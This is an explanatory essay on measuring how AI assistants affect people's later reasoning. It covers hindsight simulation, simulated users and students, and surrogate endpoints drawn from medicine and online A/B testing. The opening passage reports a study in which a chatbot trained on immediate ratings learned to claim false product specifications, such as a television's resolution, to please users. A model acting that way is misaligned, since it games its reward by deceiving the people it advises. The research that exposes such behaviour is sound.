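*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens after a conversation with a chatbot that advises people on purchases, restaurants or courses. A user who rates the advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In the experiments, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of users' choices. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that a television had a resolution it lacked.

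In their alternative, *hindsight simulation*, a model plays a buyer who chooses a product and finds out whether it meets their needs. A model rates the advice only after this. Afterwards, 200 people shopped with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. They rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met a set requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
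|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One could not tell from the immediate ratings whether a chatbot had helped people or misled them. An assistant that asks for reasons could get poor ratings at first but better results later.

The remedy is harder to apply to reasoning. A chatbot can misreport a television's resolution but can't change it, so the simulation can reveal the resolution without relying on anything the chatbot wrote. Liang and colleagues base their theoretical argument on this independence. For the letter-writer, the consequence is a change in her reasoning, which the conversation produces. A model that predicts her test score has to read the conversation, and the fluent replies that impress an immediate judge may mislead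 the model too.

### Using real later turns instead

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, avoided simulators because they doubted a simulator could imitate patients well enough. They used 2,000 real conversations between pharmacists and patients, 1,600 of them for training. At each turn, a language model read the rest of the conversation and listed the important facts the pharmacist went on to learn. The assistant being trained then wrote its own question. It earned a reward of 1 if the question targeted one of those facts, 0.5 if it was relevant but imprecise, and 0 otherwise. It also had to decide whether to continue or stop, and a wrong decision cancelled the reward for the question.

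Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of precisely targeted questions from 13 to 41 per cent, and the share of conversations it ended at the right point from 16 to 93 per cent. These figures measure agreement with pharmacists, and the later turns can't show whether another question would have helped the patient more.

A larger version ran for four weeks in a live medication service, in a test against the previous model. The headline result, 1.87 times as many conversations ending in a purchase, is relative to historical data from a service staffed by people, not to the previous model. Differences in customers or season could explain some of the increase, and a purchase does not show that the patient got the right medicine.

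A third approach learns the environment's responses from logs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* does this for agents that shop on a website, answer questions or carry out tasks in text-based worlds. The new agent chooses an action, and the *world model* generates a numerical summary of what the agent would see next. They alternate until the task ends, and another part of the model predicts the reward. The world model produces each summary by gradually removing noise from random numbers, because an early mistake could spoil the rest if it generated the summary word by word.

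Across six comparisons, the estimated ranking of agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with the real ranking, while the ranking from importance weighting averaged −0.61. But five of the comparisons ranked only five versions of an agent, which differed in how many of their actions were random, from none to all. Telling these apart is easier than ranking two competent assistants, yet the 95 per cent interval for one comparison still ran from −0.91 to 1.00. A shopping site also responds to a click the same way every time, whereas a person who has already answered two questions may respond differently to a third.

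### Whether simulated people change as real people do

Simulators have become good at sounding like people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained one to write messages that a judge could not tell from a particular user's own. Human judges who saw that user's earlier messages picked the simulator's message as the real one 57 per cent of the time for chat and 50 per cent of the time for Reddit comments. This tests whether a single message is plausible, so a simulator could pass even if its simulated user changed their mind after every objection or never changed it at all.

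Other simulators also predict how satisfied the user is. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had their models write a private rating of the assistant before each message. The training ratings came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which inferred them from real ChatGPT conversations. On new conversations, the largest simulator's ratings correlated at 0.45 with Gemini's. They also report that their simulators agreed with real users' ratings better than untrained simulators of the same size did. But even a perfect prediction of the letter-writer's rating would not show what she had learned.

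Simulated users also tend to behave alike, as Mehri, Laban and colleagues note in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026). They give the simulator a better description of each user, revised after comparing simulated conversations with the real one. Ten rounds of revision raised a model judge's fidelity score from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10. This similarity matters when an intervention affects people differently. If questions help careful users but harm hurried users just as much, tests with a simulator that always plays a careful user will show only the benefit.

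A simulated student has to make realistic mistakes and learn at a realistic pace. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, using real online maths tutoring conversations. Each simulator was given a conversation up to some point and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the student's actual message. The table compares GPT-4.1, which was only told to act like a student, with a smaller model trained on such conversations.

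| Agreement with the real student | GPT-4.1, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of message | 50% | 68% |
| Right or wrong, as the student was | 59% | 58% |
| Same error, when the student made one | 2% | 5% |
| Estimated change in knowledge (1 = identical) | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The scores for knowledge look high partly because two unrelated sets of changes, spread evenly over the five levels used, would already score 0.60. The estimates also come from a model that reads the conversation, which is the same for the real and simulated student except for the last message. No student took a later test, so the comparison covers signs of learning within a conversation and not retention. The error rates are more informative, and they imply that a tutor trained on these simulators would mostly practise correcting mistakes that its real students did not make.

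A simulator that learns too readily is just as misleading, because it makes a poor explanation look as good as a clear one. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 60 individual learners and scored how well they responded to guidance. Their chess simulators scored 0.91 out of 1. The score measures whether the simulator reaches the correct answer after the guidance, not whether the real student did. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so no real student had read it. Yang and colleagues rightly argue that a simulator that doesn't respond to guidance is useless for training a tutor, but one that reaches the correct answer after every explanation would get a perfect score. Experts preferred the chess tutor trained this way, but their ratings don't show that players improved.

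*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that simulated students can make interventions look more effective than they would be with real learners. It recommends checking how long misconceptions persist and how learners recover from errors. If developers train and evaluate a tutor with the same simulator, the simulator's faults will distort the tutor and keep the evaluation from detecting the problem.

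Forgetting is perhaps the hardest part to simulate. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) lists long-term memory among the things simulated students still lack. If a developer wants the simulated letter-writer to take her test a week later, keeping the transcript in the model's input lets her see all of it, while removing it leaves her with no memory of the conversation. For anything in between, the developer has to decide what she forgets. The model can also already recognize that a good year after a street closure does not prove that the closure caused it, so it has to answer as if it could not. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a valid simulation needs an explicit account of what the learner knows and how that changes, but the study was supposed to find out how a question changes what the letter-writer knows.

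### Language models as trial participants

A simulator might still be useful if its errors were predictable. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats a model's response as a surrogate for a person's. The method collects both kinds of response in a human trial, fits a regression that predicts the human response from the simulated one, and applies that regression to a trial with only simulated participants. This works if the simulated response captures every way the treatment affects people, and if the relationship between simulated and human responses is the same in both trials.

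Randomness in the model's responses makes the estimated effect too small. In the simplest case, with K responses averaged per participant, the regression recovers this fraction of the true effect:

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / K).

If the two variances are equal, one response per participant recovers half the effect and ten recover 91 per cent.

Persson and colleagues tried the method on headline experiments from Upworthy, an American website. In 417 tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real visitors, questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions, averaged over ten draws, gave a fall of 0.045 points, or 39 per cent of the real effect. The two most flexible regressions raised this to 0.072 and 0.079 points, still only 62 and 68 per cent of the real effect, even after learning from real clicks on other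 headlines from the same site. Persson and colleagues write that these regressions close the gap, because the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant.

Clicks happen within seconds, but the letter-writer's test is a week away. Persson and colleagues point out that estimating a long-term effect then requires two surrogate steps. In her case, researchers have to infer the question's effect on her real next message from the simulated one, and then infer its effect on her test from its effect on that real message. Each step needs its own assumptions, and the second can fail, as the experiments on rereading and recall showed. Having the simulator take the delayed test would still require delayed tests of real people to calibrate its answers.

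### Uses that tolerate an imperfect simulator

Simulation is good for finding gross failures. An assistant that asks the same question five times, never provides the letter or ignores what the user just wrote will probably do so with a crude simulator too. In the human study of CollabLLM, people complained that the assistant told to ask questions kept repeating them. A developer could have found this repetition in simulated transcripts at almost no cost.

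Using simulated users to screen versions before the human trial saves more. Testing 20 versions of a request for reasons, with 1,570 people per group, takes 31,400 people. If simulation reduces the 20 versions to five, the trial needs 7,850. Screening could discard the best version, so it makes sense to include one or two rejected versions, chosen at random, in the human trial. If they do as well as the others, the screening was not working. When a simulator learns too easily, a version's failure is also more informative than its success.

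Researchers can use simulated data to check whether an analysis recovers an effect they have built in, but the simulator's own effect sizes are a poor guide to how many people to recruit. A planner who trusted the raw Upworthy predictions would have recruited about 6.6 times as many people as needed (1/0.39²), and one whose simulator predicted twice the true effect would recruit a quarter of the number needed.

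None of these uses establishes that an intervention improves anyone's later reasoning. Persson and colleagues write that a trial on language models is correct "only by assumption", and that past data can expose a false assumption but can't confirm one for a new treatment. They suggest choosing the size of a human pilot study by weighing its cost against the expected cost of a wrong decision. If a wrong decision would cost $100,000 and simulation alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing one, the expected loss is $20,000. A pilot with 200 people at $50 each would cost $10,000. If it cut the risk to 5 per cent, the expected total would fall to $15,000. But 200 people in two groups can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.40 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would require a pilot as large as the trial it was meant to replace.

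## When an early measurement can stand in for a later one

Trials with real people are slow mainly because researchers have to wait for the last test and then persuade everyone to come back for it. A *surrogate* is an early or cheap measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. If a developer could use the number of reasons in the letter-writer's next message to predict how an intervention would change her test score a week later, the developer would have a result within a minute. Medical researchers have used surrogates for decades, sometimes with disastrous results.

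### Heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack have a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first tried such drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomised the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. So everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired effect on the surrogate.

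The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The final analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure or another heart attack, and could not explain the extra deaths. Tracking more warning signs would therefore probably not have revealed the danger.

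The extra beats did predict death, but a correlation among patients doesn't show what happens when a drug changes the beats. The number of reasons users give in a chat has the same limitation. Suppose careful users give two reasons and later score 15, while hurried users give one and score 10. Each extra reason then predicts 5 more points. But if the assistant gets everyone to add a reason without changing how anyone thinks, later scores won't rise at all.

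### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that for a surrogate to be valid, a test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of later methods, quotes his definition. Researchers usually check four conditions, as *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* does for a multiple sclerosis drug. The treatment must improve the outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must disappear once the analyst adjusts for the surrogate.

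The last condition is the most demanding. Let B be the early measurement. As before, A is the assistant's choice and Y the later score. The condition is

E[Y | A, B] = E[Y | B].

If B is the number of reasons in the next message, people who gave two reasons must have the same average score whether or not the assistant asked for them.

The CAST drugs didn't improve the outcome, but researchers could learn that only by counting deaths. The criteria can therefore support a surrogate for a treatment whose final outcome researchers have already measured, but they don't guarantee that it will work for the next treatment. A small trial can also meet the criteria by chance, because an effect that is no longer statistically significant may still exist.

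Adjusting for the surrogate can mislead even in a large trial. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose half the users are careful and half hurried, as above. Asking gets the hurried users to find a second reason, which raises their score from 10 to 12, but changes nothing for careful users. Among people who gave two reasons, those the assistant didn't ask are all careful and average 15. Those it asked are half careful and half hurried, and average 13.5. After this adjustment, asking seems to lower scores by 1.5 points, although it lowered nobody's score.

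*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for writing trial protocols, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

### The surrogate paradox

An intervention can improve a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this the *surrogate paradox* and gives the heart drugs as an example. The intervention may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause that the intervention doesn't affect. The paradox can also arise when the whole effect passes through the surrogate and nothing confounds the two.

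Suppose the surrogate is engagement, measured by how many messages a person sends. For 60 per cent of people, being asked for reasons raises engagement by one message, but they use extra messages to hand over more of the work, so each one lowers their later score by a point. The other 40 per cent use messages to argue, and each one raises their later score by 4 points, but being asked for reasons discourages them, so they send half a message less.

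| Users | Effect of asking on engagement | Effect of one more message on score | Effect of asking on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% who hand over work | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 40% who argue | −0.5 | +4 | −2 |
| Average | +0.4 | +1 | −1.4 |

On average, asking raises engagement and engagement raises scores. Multiplying the two averages predicts a gain of 0.4 points, yet asking lowers everyone's score, by 1.4 points on average. The multiplication fails because the people whose engagement rises are the ones whom engagement harms. If a is a person's effect in the first column and b their effect in the second, then

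E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b) = 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4.

An analyst could get the right answer by doing the calculation separately for each of the two kinds of user. This requires knowing which trait distinguishes them and measuring it before the assistant intervenes.

### Predicting the later score from several early measurements

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome. The method uses two datasets. In the older one, people had conversations and later took the test, but nobody recorded which intervention they got. The newer one is a randomised trial that has measured only the early results.

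Let B now stand for all the early measurements, and X for what the researchers knew about each person beforehand. From the older data, the analyst learns the *surrogate index*, which is the average later score of people with given early results and traits:

μ(b, x) = E[Y | B = b, X = x].

The analyst then calculates this prediction for everyone in the new trial and compares the two groups:

estimated effect = E[μ(B, X) | A = 1] − E[μ(B, X) | A = 0].

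If the index is linear, the predicted effect is the sum of the intervention's effects on the early measurements, each multiplied by that measurement's weight. If each extra reason predicts 5 points and asking adds 0.4 reasons, the predicted gain is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points.

The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. Assignment in the new trial must be random, or as good as random given X. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's fourth condition with X added. Among people with the same traits and early results, the intervention must make no further difference to the later score. *Comparability* means the same early results and traits predict the same later scores in both datasets.

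The last two assumptions both fail if the assistant supplied the reasons. Suppose it asks, "Did the closure bring in the shoppers, or was it the new station or the warm summer?" The woman replies that it might have been the station, which counts as another reason even though she only had to pick it from the question. If all of the 0.4 extra reasons arose this way and nobody learned anything, the true effect is zero, but the index still predicts 2 points. People who gave two reasons in the older data had thought of both themselves, while those in the new trial may have thought of only one. Counting only reasons that don't appear in the assistant's messages would help, though it would still include reasons the assistant hinted at.

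Using several early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a misleading advertisement that people click on without wanting the product. Someone who looked only at clicks would expect future sales, but the time people then spend on the website helps correct this. Athey and colleagues expect that using several tests would similarly reduce the problem of teaching to the test. For the letter-writer, a question answered without the assistant's help right after the chat could reveal reasons that she had only borrowed.

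However, Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions cannot be tested with these two datasets. To check surrogacy, researchers have to give the later test to people in a trial.

Researchers used GAIN, a job-training programme in California with nine years of follow-up, to test whether early results could stand in for later ones. They set aside the later records from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first six quarters of results and the relationship between early and late results at three other sites. The predictions came close to the programme's actual long-term effects on employment. The standard error was 35 per cent smaller than with the direct measurement, which is equivalent to having 2.4 times as many people in the trial.

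This result is encouraging, although Athey and colleagues could see the true long-term effect when they judged that six quarters were enough. Early employment also resembles later employment much more closely than a chat message resembles a test score. They propose building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term effects in several studies. Nobody seems to have started one for interventions by AI assistants.

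### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues developed another way to judge a surrogate, in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. They compare treatments instead of people, to see whether those with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Trial i provides two estimates, the effect αᵢ on the surrogate and the effect βᵢ on the outcome, and the analyst fits a line through them:

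βᵢ = c + dαᵢ + error.

If the points lie close to the line, effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. This is called *trial-level surrogacy*. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for.

Suppose researchers have tested five interventions, each in its own large trial with a test a week later.

| Intervention | Effect on reasons in the next message | Effect on later score |
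|---|---|---|
| Delay the letter by one turn | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Ask for a counterexample | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Object to a weak step | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Ask why she believes the claim | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| List possible reasons to choose from | +0.6 | 0.0 |

For the first four interventions, R² is 0.95 and the slope is 3.4 points per reason, well below the 5 points that separated careful from hurried users. On this fit, a new question that adds 0.3 reasons should raise the later score by about 0.9 points. Adding the fifth intervention lowers R² to 0.01. The surrogate works for interventions that make people think of reasons but fails for one that provides the reasons. An analyst who has tested only the first kind can't see this in the data.

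Trial-level surrogacy differs from *mediation*, which concerns how much of an intervention's effect within one trial passes through the early measurement. A surrogate can be useful without mediating anything. Writing down a reason may do nothing for the woman's later score, but if thinking about the claim produces both the written reason and the better score, trials with larger effects on one will still show larger effects on the other. In the engagement example, mediation was complete, but the average surrogate effect had the wrong sign. A mediation analysis must also rule out common causes of reasons and scores, because the researchers randomised the question but not her reply. The comparison across trials avoids this problem because both effects come from random assignment.

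A single trial can't establish trial-level surrogacy. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that an analyst can rescale almost any measurement the treatment changes to match the average effect on the outcome. Suppose an assistant's question adds an average of 0.4 reasons and 12 words to the user's next message and raises the later score by 2 points. Assigning five points to each reason reproduces that effect exactly, as does assigning one point to every six words.

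Comparing many trials can also mislead when the effects are small compared with the noise, as *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes. Imagine twenty interventions that do nothing. By chance, some groups contain a larger share of careful people, who give more reasons and also score higher. Across the twenty trials, the apparent effects on reasons and scores are therefore correlated, with a slope near the 5 points per reason found among individuals. One solution is to split each trial randomly in half and measure the effect on reasons in one half and the effect on scores in the other, because chance differences in one half don't predict those in the other.

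Collecting this kind of evidence for conversations requires many participants. A trial that can detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations needs about 3,140 people, so ten trials need 31,400, all of whom have to take the later test. Using one control group for all ten would reduce the number to 17,270, but if that group happened to be unusually weak, all ten interventions would look good on both measurements.

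### What online companies have found

Companies that run thousands of randomised tests a year have the most experience with this problem. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with 1,098 treatment groups. The researchers used the first 14 days to predict the average of a daily measure over 63 days. The prediction and the full measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Of the changes that were predicted to be significant improvements, 79 per cent were significant improvements over the full 63 days, and these made up 65 per cent of all such improvements. None of the changes predicted to be improvements was significantly harmful.

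The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 79 per cent of the treatment groups showed no significant effect at 63 days, and someone who always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The figure also seems slightly too high. The 14-day prediction found no significant effect in about 86.5 per cent of groups, so it can have matched the 63-day result in at most about 92.5 per cent. Some agreement is also guaranteed because the first 14 days make up 22 per cent of the 63-day average. The letter-writer's test has no such overlap, since none of it takes place during the chat.

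Missing a third of the improvements may be acceptable to Netflix. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53 per cent more tests would make up for it, and two-week tests free up more than enough time to run them. An education researcher who has to recruit every participant can't add tests so easily.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to treat based only on revenue from the first one to six months had no detectable benefit. Predicting the later outcome therefore worked better than treating an early result as the goal. However, Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison with a policy based on the true outcome had little statistical power.

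In a workshop, Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. The experts also found it hard to improve on an *autosurrogate*, which is the outcome itself measured over a shorter period, such as a week's use of a service as a predictor of six months' use. They preferred surrogates learned from experiments to ones learned from observation, because active users tend to stay active for reasons unrelated to any change to the product.

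The report's optimism about surrogates rests partly on a selected set of tests. Companies usually stop a test early if the change is plainly bad, so they have less evidence about whether surrogates predict harm. The report acknowledges that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time, and concludes that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

The exceptions matter more for a reasoning assistant. Sigerson and colleagues report that sign reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of what people get:

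| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Bing made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining searches | They came back less often |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

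Asking a question instead of answering resembles these changes, since it makes the conversation less convenient now for the sake of a later benefit. As with Bing, more messages could mean that people are thinking harder or that they are struggling to get what they came for. The finding that reversals are rare on websites is therefore weak reassurance, especially since gains during practice reversed on a later test in memory experiments and in the school trial in Turkey.

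The warning about *metric gaming* applies here too. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company that finds that people who are active after a week are also active after 60 days, and then sends a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60. A developer could make the same mistake by finding that the reasons people give predict their test scores, and then training an assistant to extract as many reasons as possible. The relationship held when people gave reasons because they had thought about the question, and it may not hold when the assistant prompts them for reasons.

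### Pools of past experiments

Companies with enough completed experiments can use trial-level surrogacy directly. Netflix used 123 past tests to check a new early metric and has since calculated it for 257 tests, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). In *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), Hartog, Lei and colleagues studied 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. They predicted each experiment's effect on day 55 from its daily effects on days 6 to 19, using a line fitted to the past experiments whose early effects had followed the most similar course.

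This method predicted the later effects much better than methods that first predict the outcome in each group and then take the difference. The surrogate index's assumptions also did not hold in the data. Treatment effects changed over time differently from the outcomes themselves (p = 0.000023), so a relationship learned from ordinary users would have biased predictions of the effects. For about 77 per cent of roughly 1,000 metrics, the relationship between early and late effects also differed significantly between similar experiments and the rest.

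The same result would count against a universal measure of good conversation. If early and late effects relate differently even among one delivery company's experiments, a surrogate validated on interventions that ask people for reasons may not work for those that raise objections or withhold answers. Hartog and colleagues could look for similar past experiments because they had 196 to search, far more than the number of AI trials with a delayed test.

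### Noise makes effects look smaller, and confounding can make them look larger

A message is also a poor record of what someone thought. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that the treatment changes a hidden state, such as how carefully a person weighs evidence, which researchers can observe only through noisy proxies. The noise makes the estimated effect too small, as it does with noisy simulated responses, and using more proxies reduces this bias.

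If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, one sign recovers 20 per cent of the effect, four recover half and sixteen recover 80 per cent. Relying on a single coded message or test question could therefore make a useful intervention appear to have almost no effect.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If one language model codes sixteen messages and always mistakes confident wording for reasoning, the errors don't average out. Sixteen measures of the same skill also don't help much if the intervention mainly changes a different one. Lal and colleagues show that the most useful measures to add are those that cover what the existing ones capture worst. For the letter-writer, that may be whether she thinks to question a claim without being told to.

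Confounding usually inflates the estimate, whereas noise shrinks it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes of early and late results make a surrogate index overstate long-term effects. In the earlier examples, the slope of 5 points per reason overstated the effect because it included the difference between careful and hurried people. An analyst who doesn't know the size of either bias can't tell whether the estimate is too large or too small.

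### Which early measurements look most promising

Reasons a person volunteers after the assistant has stopped asking for them are a better candidate to stand in for the later measurement than reasons she gives in direct reply to its question. For a fair comparison, coders should look at the same later turn in both groups without knowing which intervention the person got, and ignore reasons the assistant had already mentioned. The analysis also has to account for people who leave before that turn.

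An unaided question straight after the conversation is probably better still, because it is the nearest thing to an autosurrogate for a later test, the assistant can't supply the answer, and everyone can get the same question. The results can still be misleading about what lasts. The immediate gain at Middlebury College was still there a week later, but in the experiment on rereading and recall, the method that proved better later looked worse at first. An unaided test after two days would have shown the better method ahead, so a short delay may be worth the inconvenience if the aim is to learn what people can do months later.

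None of these measurements seems to have a published record of matching delayed effects across many interventions. To test volunteered reasons, researchers would need randomised trials that include some interventions likely to break the relationship between the early and later measurements, such as an assistant that lists reasons for people to repeat. To test the immediate question, they would need to include interventions whose benefits fade quickly, such as a worked answer to a very similar problem. A surrogate that ranks these interventions correctly would be much more convincing than one tested only on variations of a good question. Researchers would also have to repeat some trials when the model changes, since the new model may put more hints into its questions.

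### Using a surrogate without relying on it

Researchers can take the early measurement from everyone, give the later test to only a random sample, and combine the two with a doubly robust estimator, which doesn't require the early measurement to be a valid surrogate for the later one.

Suppose 3,000 people answer some unaided questions after the chat and a random 600 take the test a week later. If early and late scores have correlation r within each group, the information is equivalent to this number of later tests:

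1 / [(1 − r²)/600 + r²/3,000].

For r = 0.7 that is about 987, and for r = 0.5 it is 750. If the correlation is zero, the early questions add nothing, but they don't bias the result.

Assuming surrogacy can make the estimate more precise, but it risks bias. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) calculate one estimate without this assumption and several with it, each using different surrogates. They use the first estimate to judge how biased the others may be, then pick the one with the smallest estimated combined error from bias and noise. In simulations, this procedure balanced bias and noise well whether or not surrogacy held.

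The procedure can detect a bias only if it is large compared with the noise in the safe estimate. With the equivalent of 987 later tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.12 standard deviations on either side of that estimate. The typical effect in education trials is 0.10 standard deviations, so a surrogate could be wrong by that much and still pass.

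## When ratings such as "thought-provoking" fail to stand in for outcomes

The easiest measurement to collect in the running example is S, the judge's rating of how thought-provoking the assistant's reply is. A language model can rate thousands of replies in an afternoon, but S measures only the assistant's text, and the developer wants to know about the letter-writer's reasoning.

### What a valid rating could mean

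Suppose a judge rates the question "Why do you think the closure caused the good year?" 9 out of 10. A developer who calls this rating valid could mean that human readers would also give the question a 9. The developer could also mean that the rating is correct, for instance because the question targets a weak step in the argument. Or the developer could mean that people who get questions rated 9 reason better a week later than people who get questions rated 5.

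Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Human readers can agree with a judge and still be wrong if they all mistake a solemn tone for depth. A question can also target exactly the right step and have no effect if the woman skips it.

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* defines five levels of help, from no real help to a complete solution. Two researchers independently labelled 300 chatbot replies and agreed on 95 per cent of them. A language model then matched their final labels on 75 per cent of the replies set aside for testing. Across all 300 replies, it labelled 57 complete solutions as explanations and made the opposite mistake nine times.

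The researchers used this model to label 14,637 replies to 203 students, who also took three exams without a chatbot. The average level of help a student received did little to predict exam scores. Adding it to a statistical model that already included earlier grades and the kinds of messages students sent increased the explained variance by one or two percentage points. None of these increases was statistically significant, and the estimated effect of help changed sign on the third exam.

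This is weak evidence that the level of help makes no difference, because the level hardly varied. Explanations and complete solutions made up over 95 per cent of replies, and only 43 replies were hints. Adjusting for students' messages may also have removed part of any effect. Students asked a conceptual question after 40.5 per cent of explanations but only 26 per cent of complete solutions, and if such questions help people learn, the level of help could matter partly through them. But the study shows that researchers can carefully check a description of the assistant's text and still not know whether the text helped anyone.

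### Evaluations that stop before the learner

Many evaluations of AI tutors don't measure learning. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (De Souza, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), six human judges talked with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek about beginners' C programming exercises. The judges told each model to teach in one of three ways, including by Socratic questioning, and scored the result against set criteria. ChatGPT and Gemini scored higher than DeepSeek. The scores reflect the judges' views of each model's teaching style, but they don't measure what a beginner would learn.

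In *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) studied agreement between raters by having specialists who build teaching software compare pairs of replies written for an assistant in a digital textbook. The specialists agreed more often when the screen showed where each reply broke certain standards of trustworthiness. The display also helped them notice risks they had overlooked. But showing everyone the same warnings can produce agreement even when the warnings are wrong, so higher agreement doesn't establish that the specialists were choosing better replies.

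*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* shows how common this is by classifying 88 studies of conversational tutors according to the strongest evidence each provided about learners.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| How well one component or reply works | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching | 49 |
| Later behaviour in the task or conversation | 17 |
| Learning by real people | 9 |
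| Transfer, or retention after a delay | 1 |

Of the 88 studies, 61 present evidence only about the tutor. According to the review, this shouldn't be read as a failure rate, since a study that builds a better simulated student, for example, may not claim that anyone learned. But of the 62 studies in which the tutor had an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measured human learning.

### Studies that measured both ratings and outcomes

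The letter-writer's own opinion might be a better guide than a judge's, since she has read the reply. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested this kind of evidence with 24 spreadsheet users. Each person shortlisted either charities to fund or films for a family evening, with help from an AI that suggested criteria. For half of them, each suggestion came with a "provocation", a short critique such as a reminder that a larger grant doesn't guarantee a larger impact.

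People who saw the provocations generally agreed that they had helped them think critically. Only this group could answer the question, so there are no ratings to compare theirs with. On the measures that covered both groups, Drosos and colleagues found little evidence of an effect. People who saw provocations made shortlists that overlapped less with one another. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median overlap was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without for charities, and 0.55 and 0.77 for films. These differences weren't statistically significant, and less overlap doesn't show better reasoning, because people choosing at random would also overlap very little. The two groups took almost the same number of actions in the program (155 and 152).

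The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 12 people per group, it had a 47 per cent chance of detecting even a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, and the chance reached the usual target of 80 per cent only for effects of 1.2. The groups' questionnaire scores differed by about 0.45 to 0.49 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.45 takes about 78 people per group, by the formula used earlier.

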